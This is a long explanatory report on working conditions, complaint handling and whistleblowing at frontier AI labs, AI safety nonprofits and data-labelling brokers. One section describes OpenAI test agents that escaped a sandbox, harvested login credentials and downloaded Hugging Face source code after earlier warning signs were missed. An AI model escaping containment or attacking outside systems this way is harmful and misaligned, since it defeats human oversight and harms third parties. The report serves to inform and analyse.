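# Working conditions, career risk and the reporting of harm in AI labs and AI safety organisations

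## Who works in AI labs and AI safety organisations, and what harm they report

People who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or work to make it safe report two kinds of harm. One is harm to workers, such as harassment, discrimination, bullying or overwork. The other is danger to the public from systems that workers believe their employer is testing too little or releasing too soon. Reports of danger drew wide attention in 2024, when current and former employees of leading AI companies, joined by outside researchers, signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signers argued that they were among the few people able to hold the companies to account, and they asked for anonymous ways to raise risks with boards, regulators and independent organisations. Much of what the public knows about conditions inside these organisations comes from workers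 who spoke up, and employers dispute a good deal of it.

### The three groups of workers

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They have grown very fast. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026). Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from its registration statement reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four in five of its employees had therefore worked there for less than two years, and few of them can have seen how the company handled a complaint before 2025.

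AI safety organisations are nonprofits, institutes and research groups whose main purpose is to reduce risks from AI. They are far smaller than the labs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the whole field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. That total includes safety teams inside the labs, so the nonprofits and institutes employ fewer. The estimates draw on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and the author calls the final numbers intuitive guesses. One commenter noted that past revisions had all been upwards and inferred that the true technical count might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. The post's data imply an average of nine or ten people per organisation. A group of that size seldom has a personnel department, and colleagues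 can often guess who made a complaint.

Contract workers are the largest group and the hardest to count. They write prompts for AI models, grade the answers and correct the mistakes, usually through brokers such as Mercor, Surge AI and Outlier. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes these brokers as middlemen between skilled freelancers and the labs. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, while Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, according to a Verge and New York Magazine report excerpted on the blog beSpacific. The two figures are not comparable, because a person registered with a company may not have had a task in months.

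Pay varies just as widely. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Mercor advertises an average of $111 an hour for its experts, compared with $31 for AI trainers generally in its own compilation of salary data. Some data labellers say they earn as little as three euros an hour. A surgeon earning a side income and a labeller who depends on the work for rent are both "contract workers", but they run very different risks when they complain.

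### Workplace harm and safety concerns

A freelance communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria took a contract, through a broker, to train models for a leading AI lab. Victoria told Bianet that the client then sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that work that ran over the limit went unpaid.

A safety concern is a worker's concern that the employer's AI systems or practices endanger people outside the organisation. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, unnamed insiders told journalists in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI did not contact the companies in its casebook, so its account includes no reply from OpenAI.

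The two complaints would be handled differently. Employment law has covered unpaid wages, harassment and discrimination for decades, and agencies exist to receive such complaints, but hurried testing may not break any law. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns (2026) also separates the two. A report of misconduct, which includes harassment and discrimination, can lead to an investigation in which someone gathers documents, interviews those involved and decides whether anyone broke a law or a company rule. For an AI safety concern, the company's compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The two categories overlap somewhat, because OpenAI also counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct.

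OpenAI tells staff they may go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, or the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law on workers' collective rights. It points them to the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues or breaches of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. It asks contract workers to take misconduct reports to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

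Safety concerns are also harder to prove than pay complaints. A worker with a pay complaint can produce timesheets and messages, which mostly concern the worker. Someone who says that a model is dangerous usually needs test results or internal plans. These belong to the company, and a non-disclosure agreement (a contract that forbids sharing confidential information) probably covers them. Judging whether a model is dangerous also takes technical expertise, and competent colleagues may honestly disagree.

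The same worker can have a complaint about working conditions and a concern about safety. AIWI lists a September 2025 case in which more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI reported that Grok, the company's chatbot, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. An annotator who has to look at such material has a complaint about working conditions, and the chatbot producing it is a safety concern. If an employer later dismisses a worker who raised both, it may matter a great deal which one led to the dismissal, because the law may protect only one of them.

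### The terms of reporting

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, either inside the organisation, such as the board, or outside it, such as a newspaper.

Retaliation means punishing a worker for raising a concern, for example by dismissal, demotion or a bad reference. OpenAI's definition also includes subtler treatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone who spoke up, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Most arguments about retaliation are over whether an action was punishment or performance management, such as an overdue review, and the worker and manager may both believe what they say.

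A protected disclosure is a report whose content and recipient meet a law's conditions, so that retaliation for it is illegal. A worker might be protected when telling a regulator something but not when telling a reporter the same thing. European Union law, as OpenAI notes in its policy, protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for instance when an earlier report did not lead to proper action in time. OpenAI (2026) said its policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", but a company cannot decide by policy which disclosures the law protects. It can only promise not to retaliate, and a worker may or may not be able to enforce that promise in court.

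To be protected, the person reporting must also qualify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the request of the state's governor, defines whistleblower protections as safeguards for "individuals (generally employees)" and treats whether to cover contractors as a central open question. According to the report, wider coverage might make companies more accountable but also require more reporting channels and legal work. Given the numbers above, the decision about contractors affects more people than any other choice about who qualifies.

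The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and promises to restrict who else finds out, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it. OpenAI offers both options. It shares names only with people who need them, and it runs a hotline, the Integrity Line, through which it says it cannot identify anonymous reporters. Anonymity is easier to preserve when many people could have made the complaint. Dozens of people may have seen a test schedule, but usually only one or two were in the room when a manager shouted at someone, so an investigator can hardly put that allegation to the manager without revealing who made it.

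### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard description of the choice such a worker faces comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). The organisation can learn from departures that something is wrong, but complaints also let it learn what the problem is. Hirschman thought that people who can leave easily have less reason to complain. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and gives complaints more time to work.

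A lab loses the people best able to say what has gone wrong when its most worried safety researchers resign. Hirschman described the same problem in a declining public school, where the parents who care most about quality move their children first.

The theory fits employment imperfectly, because managers have power over workers that shops do not have over customers. A loyal employee may keep quiet because a manager might see a complaint as disloyal. Later writers therefore added another response, staying on and saying nothing, which they called "neglect" or "toleration", among other names. It is probably the most common response, and it leaves almost no record.

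Leaving has different consequences for the three groups. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion on paper on 30 June 2026, including about $50 billion in options that holders had already earned and could exercise. Much of the rest depends on conditions that ordinarily include staying at the company. An employee of a safety nonprofit has much less money at stake but works in a field of perhaps one or two thousand people, where the next employer may well know the last one. Contract workers can stop at any time, but a broker can replace them just as quickly, so speaking up gains them little.

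Exit and voice can also go together. Hirschman accepted this in 1993, after mass departures from East Germany in 1989 had led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Jack Poulson, a Google employee, spent about a month asking within the company for explanations of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned against it publicly. According to AIWI, all six named whistleblowers in its casebook tried internal channels before reporting outside their companies. A non-disparagement agreement can prevent workers from combining exit and voice by forbidding those who leave from criticising their former employer, even with public facts.

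### How far to trust each kind of evidence

A court's judgment or a regulator's finding after a contested hearing deserves the most weight, because both sides could produce documents and challenge witnesses. But a worker can win a retaliation case without anyone deciding whether the danger they reported was real.

A court complaint is much weaker evidence, though newspapers often quote the two in the same tone. The plaintiff's lawyers write it. When the employer asks an American court to dismiss the case at the start, the judge generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. A judge's decision to let a lawsuit go ahead therefore proves very little about what happened. Many cases then settle, which usually leaves the facts undecided.

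The reliability of a company's statement depends partly on the consequences of making a false one. Anthropic gave its headcount in a securities filing, where a material misstatement can bring legal liability. OpenAI's assurance that it does not tolerate retaliation is good evidence that it has such a rule, but poor evidence that it follows it. Judging that would require figures on how many people reported something and what happened to them. Surveys that companies fill in about themselves have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a nonprofit's effort to grade AI companies on safety, let companies choose "prefer not to answer" and skip the whole whistleblowing section, and at least one did. Staff surveys also depend on who replies, and workers who fear being identified may not.

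Readers cannot easily check press reports that rely on unnamed sources, although a careful reporter knows who the sources are and has asked the company for a response. When several outlets carry the same story, that does not mean each has confirmed it independently. For example, the OpenAI headcount in Tetley's article, which Bloomberg and Fortune both carried, comes from two people whom the Financial Times did not name.

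Signed essays are valuable evidence of what the writer saw, because the writer has a reputation to lose and can answer questions. They are much less valuable as evidence of what managers intended. Forum posts range from documented investigations to rumour, but readers can correct them publicly. For example, a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that one organisation appeared twice in the data, and the author agreed to remove the duplicate. When the facts are personal, as in the dispute over the nonprofit Nonlinear, even a long public argument can fail to settle who is right.

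All of these sources have selection bias. People with a grievance have more reason than contented colleagues to write about their employer. But workers who have signed restrictive agreements, or who need a visa or a reference, may stay silent about serious harm. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. AIWI chose its 22 cases, six named and 16 anonymous, from more than 70 it reviewed. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five, which could mean that these companies behave worse, that more reporters cover them, or that their staff are more willing to talk.

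Comparison groups are mostly missing. To say that AI labs treat workers badly, one would want complaint rates from similar software companies, measured in the same way. For whistleblowing, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) comes closest to providing a comparison. It examines 30 whistleblowers across 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and helps explain why people report and how the process unfolds. But everyone in the sample spoke up, so the study cannot show how many others saw the same things and kept quiet, and its cases end before the current AI boom.

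Employers often cannot respond in full to a complaint, because privacy duties and pending lawsuits keep personnel files closed. Even the person who complained may not learn the result. OpenAI, for example, promises to explain outcomes only as far as privacy and its legal obligations allow. In any contested dismissal, including those at OpenAI in 2026, a company that dismissed someone for poor work may feel able to say only that it disputes the account, and a company with something to hide would say the same. A refusal to comment is therefore weak evidence either way. An email or a performance review from before the complaint is usually better evidence than what either side says afterwards.

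## Working conditions inside frontier labs

Frontier labs compete to release the most capable model, and launch dates shape much of the working day. When a launch is close, everyone works longer hours, and managers have a reason to refuse a colleague who asks for more testing. High pay makes the hours easier to accept, but it also means employees lose more if they leave or fall out with the company.

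### Hours, turnover and pay

Labs seldom publish figures on working hours, so most of the evidence comes from leaked memos, interviews and essays. The New York Times reported that in February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the staff building Gemini, the company's main family of AI models, that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. In June 2025 Wired reported that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week, and that the company planned to close almost entirely for a week to let them rest. In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported weeks of 80 to 100 hours among leading researchers and executives at several labs. Brin's figure was advice, and the press reports concern some of the busiest people, so the average hours of other staff, such as recruiters and accountants, can't be inferred from them.

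Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, described the launch of Codex, the company's coding agent, in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). His team built and released it in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights and through most weekends, with a newborn at home, and wrote that he had not worked so hard in nearly a decade. He admired how quickly a small group could act on a good idea, thought everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing, and did not mean his account as a complaint. But French-Owen had founded a company before and probably tolerates such weeks better than most people. An employee with less say over the project, or with an illness, could find the same schedule much harder.

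OpenAI roughly tripled in size during his year there, to more than 3,000 people, and he wrote that communication and reporting lines broke down as a result. He also found the company very secretive and could not tell people in detail what he was working on. Such secrecy protects commercial plans, but it leaves a worried employee with few people to ask whether the worry is reasonable.

Priorities can also change suddenly. In 2026 OpenAI gave up video generation and began building a single app for chat, coding and browsing. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company would not have enough computing power even for its two top priorities. A team can therefore lose months of work for reasons unrelated to the quality of that work. Meta confirmed in October 2025 that it was cutting about 600 jobs from its AI division, only months after an expensive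 recruiting drive. At xAI, half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that he had reorganised it to work faster and that this had meant parting with some people.

Data on turnover are a little better than data on hours. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. These people joined before most of the labs' recent growth, so retention may be different in 2026.

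High retention does not prove that people are content, because those who leave early usually give up shares they have not yet earned. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning in September 2026 to go public within a year, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. This gives exhausted employees at both companies a strong financial reason to stay a little longer.

### The Hugging Face breach and the warnings before it

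In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). OpenAI had given them hacking tasks to test their abilities, and had switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated software environment, to contain them. The agents got out, collected login credentials and downloaded source code from Hugging Face. They did much of this within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

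OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier. In its August report on the breach, it said that the first escape attempts took place in May and that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models were reaching the web. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, was more blunt, writing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

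An outside researcher later found that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that this attempt had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what the company's report described.

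Two employees had also emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times investigation, drew on the messages. Executives did answer the employees, despite the article's headline, and said that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures afterwards.

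Messages that reporters have read are better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' accounts. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening its test systems.

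It is unclear whether the breach would have happened if executives had listened. Better monitoring might have prevented it, because by OpenAI's own account the agents were running without the systems that automatically review and block risky actions. But the internal team spotted models on the web in May, and the attack still happened in July. Monitoring only helps if someone has the authority to halt a test that a launch depends on and is willing to do so.

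According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), OpenAI staff had been complaining about security to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Reuters relied on five people it did not name.

Outsiders sometimes met a similar reception. In July 2026, the security firm Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. Frenkel and colleagues reported that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the lengths the firm had gone to "pretty sad". Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

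Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed failures like OpenAI's, in which their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training at OpenAI but added that other companies were not much better.

In late September 2026, however, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. The breach had already made the danger of carrying on obvious, so this is weaker evidence of how the company treats warnings before anything has gone wrong.

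### Disputes over OpenAI's culture

A few days later David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its framework for handling severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

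Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He accepted that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), but wrote that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). OpenAI needs those failures to learn what to fix, which may be acceptable when a failure is an embarrassing chatbot answer, but much less so when hundreds of agents break into another company.

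He called his colleagues smart and hard-working people who tried to make good choices, and blamed the trouble on "perpetual sprints" between launches and the confidence of people who had succeeded by being confident. He argued that nuclear plants and busy airports use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster, and he wanted AI companies to bring in that expertise. According to Mint, he also wanted them to hold off building significantly more capable systems until new science could show that such models behave safely when nobody is watching.

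Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the pace made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit because the sprints left no time for voice.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. It also cited more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. The cancelled Astra launch supports part of this reply but does not answer Robinson's argument, because holding back a model after it fails a test still means finding problems late.

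Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his job was to explain the models and their risks to the public. That job put him in a good position to see how safety was treated across successive launches, though he was less able to judge particular technical safeguards. He did not think OpenAI was unusual, and called incidents like the breach "typical of the industry", given how fast people work, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*.

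California is suing OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" and rapid development over safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. This is one side's allegation. The legal claims concern public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a court could decide them without ruling on working conditions there.

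OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments. Bonta's office has complained that the company did not answer its detailed questions about other incidents, and has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. If the case gets far enough that the two sides must exchange documents, internal messages may show far better than essays or press interviews how managers weighed launch dates against safety.

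### Jacob Coxon's resignation and distress among staff

Rest can relieve the exhaustion caused by long hours, but not the fear that some lab employees have of what they are building. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself and far exceeds human ability. He had worked at the two companies for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.

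Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake for humanity, while those at Anthropic understood it well but felt locked into a race because they expected a less careful company to get there first otherwise. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him calling this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not settle in its internal chats.

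Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months without any stock, which he told Axios takes six months to vest. He could hardly have been trying to raise the value of his own shares. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. His resignation is good evidence of what a researcher who had worked at two labs believed about the future, but not of misconduct at Anthropic. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

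Many colleagues agreed with Coxon. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that he had said what they had all been saying, and another was glad that he "took the group chat public", The Irish Times reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, an estimate that Financial Express wrongly attributed to Anthropic. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and was not on course to have one, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

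It is to Anthropic's credit that a senior researcher could write this while still working there, but a junior employee could not safely assume the same tolerance. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, told the reporters that lab staff had long kept quiet in public for fear of seeming alarmist or extreme.

Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed Coxon's posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called on the companies to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote about being worried "that AI will kill us all". Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and encouraged those who stayed at the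 labs to think about how to use their leverage.

In response, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Amodei and several other leading figures had already signed a July statement on gaining the option to slow down. Both workers and executives feared the technology and felt unable to slow down alone.

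The Irish Times report rests on interviews with a dozen employees across companies that employ thousands. Those interviews can show that the fear exists at several labs and that colleagues share it, but not what fraction of staff feel it, or how many sleep badly or have sought treatment.

Workers who left earlier in 2026 had different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote in February of repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Sharma gave no specific incident. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Tech Brew (2026) reported. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI amid its deal with the Pentagon, but wrote of "deep respect" for Altman and the team and of pride in what they had built, according to Gizmodo. Some headlines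 count all of these as safety resignations, which exaggerates how much the leavers agree.

### Two studies of workers who stay silent

A survey in October 2026 appeared to show that lab workers were not speaking freely, although several departures had suggested that they were. Movchan Agency ran the survey and published it on its own blog. The technology site Tech.co's headline was that 82 per cent of AI workers stay quiet on safety. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of respondents had at some time kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and that 54 per cent had done so more than once.

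The headline overstates what the question measured. The 82 per cent would include someone who let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy in a sales meeting as well as someone who hid a fear that a model could help to build a weapon. The question also covers any occasion in the past, so a person who stayed silent once and spoke up ten times counts as silent. The label "AI workers" is broad enough to include a bank's machine-learning engineer, so the figure does not measure the rate at OpenAI or Anthropic.

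As with other staff surveys, the result depends on who replied. Nobody can tell whether 82 per cent is unusual without asking the same question of staff in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals or aviation. It may not be, since most people in most jobs have probably let something pass in a meeting without objecting.

Respondents were asked why they had stayed silent, and 42 per cent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity or vesting. Workers can escape a bad manager by changing jobs, but a blacklist would still affect them at the next lab. These answers show what workers fear, but do not establish that companies keep blacklists or take shares away.

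Alessia Vlasceanu, who led a University of Manchester study, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted to add but could not. The university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) attributes this to deadlines, commercial pressure, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed over rigour. Vlasceanu said that raising concerns in the organisations the engineers described "costs you professionally".

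Unlike a percentage, interviews like these can explain how people come to stay silent. They cannot show how widespread the silence is, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings. The study also did not focus on frontier labs. Engineers in finance and chip-making describe similar obstacles, which suggests that some of what people blame on the AI race is normal in corporate jobs. Labs may still be worse, because their deadlines are tighter and their shares are worth more, but neither study tests that.

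The Manchester findings closely fit the OpenAI emails. The two employees knew what was wrong and told the right people, but the schedule still took priority. Training staff to recognise risks, or telling them to be braver, would have made no difference in that case.

### Harassment, discrimination and bullying

Much less is publicly known about how people in frontier labs treat one another. The best-documented complaints concern Google DeepMind and predate the current AI boom. In 2019 the company placed Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, on leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2021 that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate complaints that Suleyman bullied staff, and had then removed most of his management duties. He moved to Google as a vice-president. Suleyman said he had accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard" and that his management style was at times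 not constructive. He apologised to those affected.

His choice of words shows how a demanding pace can turn into bullying. A manager who shouts about a missed deadline may see the shouting as urgency, and colleagues who work the same hours may find it normal. Investigators then have to judge the manager's behaviour as well as the workload. In this case the company investigated and acted, but staff saw the person they had complained about take a senior job at the parent company.

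A second complaint had a different outcome. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that a former DeepMind employee had accused the company of mishandling allegations of sexual misconduct against a senior colleague. DeepMind said it had investigated thoroughly and dismissed the colleague without severance pay. Both accounts could be true, since a company can reach a proper result through a process that is slow or painful for the person who complained.

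The clearest records on discrimination cover whole parent companies. In 2025, Google agreed to pay $50 million to settle a lawsuit alleging racial bias against Black employees, while denying that it had treated anyone improperly. The settlement provides no information specific to DeepMind.

The small number of public cases is not good evidence that harassment is rare in the labs. Safety researchers who resign over AI's risks to humanity can expect a magazine to publish their reasons, but people harassed by a manager often want privacy, may settle on confidential terms, and have little to gain from search results that link their name to the case for years. Labs could help, without identifying anyone, by publishing how many complaints they receive, how many they uphold and how long investigations take.

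## Working conditions in AI safety nonprofits and research institutes

Small safety nonprofits, unlike labs with thousands of employees, could not publish their complaint figures without revealing who was involved. Many of these nonprofits grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Staff often find their jobs, flatmates and partners through the same conferences and friends, so someone who falls out with a manager can lose their home and social circle as well as their job.

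### Why small organisations carry more risk

An employee of a large company can complain about a manager to the manager's boss. A founder has only a board above them. In a young nonprofit, the founder may have chosen the board members, who hear about the staff mostly from the founder. Funders could also ask questions, but they tend to judge a project by its results and seldom meet junior staff.

Personnel departments write contracts, run payroll and keep records of complaints, though employees often suspect that they exist to protect the company. When nobody does these jobs, people have to rely on memory and chat messages to settle disputes about pay or duties.

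Some small groups also live or travel together. This saves money and can be fun, but an employee who wants to resign while abroad must first find somewhere else to stay. If the employer covers rent and food in place of a normal salary, the employee may have saved too little to leave. Friendship and romance add to the difficulty, because a manager who is close to an employee learns details about their health, family and money that most bosses don't know.

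A handful of grantmakers fund much of the field, and they ask people they trust about applicants. A bad word from a former boss can therefore hurt an applicant's chances with several funders. A false rumour about a founder may likewise reach every likely funder before the founder hears it.

People who believe that AI could kill everyone may also put up with treatment they would refuse elsewhere, or feel selfish for complaining about it. People who handle complaints also feel pressure to put the work first. In *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Julia Wise (2022) described the trade-offs she faced when handling complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the effective altruism movement's main conferences. She did not want to hamper hiring and projects too much when talent was scarce, but she also did not want people to "get away with bad stuff if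 they're also producing impact".

It is hard to say how often any of this leads to serious harm, because public cases and staff surveys from 2025 and 2026 are scarce, and the best-documented disputes concern events several years earlier, when the field was much smaller. Conditions may have improved since then, or people may be complaining in private.

### The Nonlinear dispute

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021. It ran small projects for the EA movement, including a podcast of forum posts, writing prizes and support for new charities. The founders travelled from country to country with Spartz's brother Drew, who also worked for Nonlinear. Two employees with little work experience, known publicly by the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe, each lived and travelled with them for several months. Both had left by mid-2022.

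Ben Pace managed an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. When Woods and Drew Spartz asked to visit in March 2023, two people warned him about how Nonlinear had treated former staff. He let them visit but started asking questions. Over the next six months he spent about 320 hours investigating. He interviewed 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders, promising most of them strict confidentiality, and read texts and bank records that Alice gave him.

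Pace published his findings on the EA Forum in early September 2023. He reported that Alice and Chloe had no legal employment, received about $1,000 a month on top of their living costs, saw few people besides the founders and their guests, and did all the menial work in the house. He also reported that Chloe had driven on errands without a licence almost daily for a month or two, and that Woods had asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border. Pace thought that both had good reason to fear retaliation if they spoke, and this was why he was unwilling to work with Nonlinear again. At the top of the post, he told readers that he had looked for negative information and that they should allow for this. After publishing, he paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each for their time and courage.

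Pace talked to the founders for three hours, about 60 hours before he published the post. They told him that much of it was false and asked for a week to gather proof, but he refused. They then wrote that if he published the draft unchanged, they would sue him and his employer, Lightcone, for libel. Nonlinear later said it made the threat only because Pace would not look at its evidence, and that it decided against suing because a lawsuit would "increase p(doom)", meaning the probability of an AI catastrophe. The founders may well have wanted only the extra week, but a libel case is expensive even for the winner, so a threat to sue can silence someone whose story is true. Unlike Pace, Alice and Chloe had no employer to support them.

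Nonlinear's full reply came in December 2023, with an appendix of about 200 pages containing contracts, messages and interview recordings. Nonlinear argued that the accusations were almost all false, misleading or exaggerated accounts of normal things. It said that Chloe had a written contract and knew before accepting the job that it included housework. It also said that her boyfriend had lived with the group for two of her five months, and that Alice had spent about half of her four months living and working elsewhere. According to Nonlinear, the founders taught Chloe to drive because she wanted to learn, and would have paid for taxis.

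Ozy Brennan, a blogger with no part in the dispute, compared the entire reply with Pace's post and found mistakes in both. Pace had written that Chloe risked jail for driving without a licence, when she risked a $50 fine. He had also written that only Alice went through Nonlinear's programme for new charities, although several others had. Woods, the reply's main author, repeatedly put quotation marks around her own paraphrases, which made her critics sound cruder than they were. She also rebutted one sentence as if it were Chloe's, when Pace had written it about his own impressions.

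Brennan noticed that the two sides agreed on the outline of what had happened and disagreed mainly about whether it was bad. Alice and Chloe worked for people who were also their housemates, friends and mentors. Alice dated Drew Spartz, a colleague and her boss's brother, though Woods advised against it. When Alice worried about money, Woods told her as a friend that the worry was anxiety, but Woods also helped decide her pay. Chloe arranged outings that everyone was meant to enjoy, and the founders saw this as both her job and her social life.

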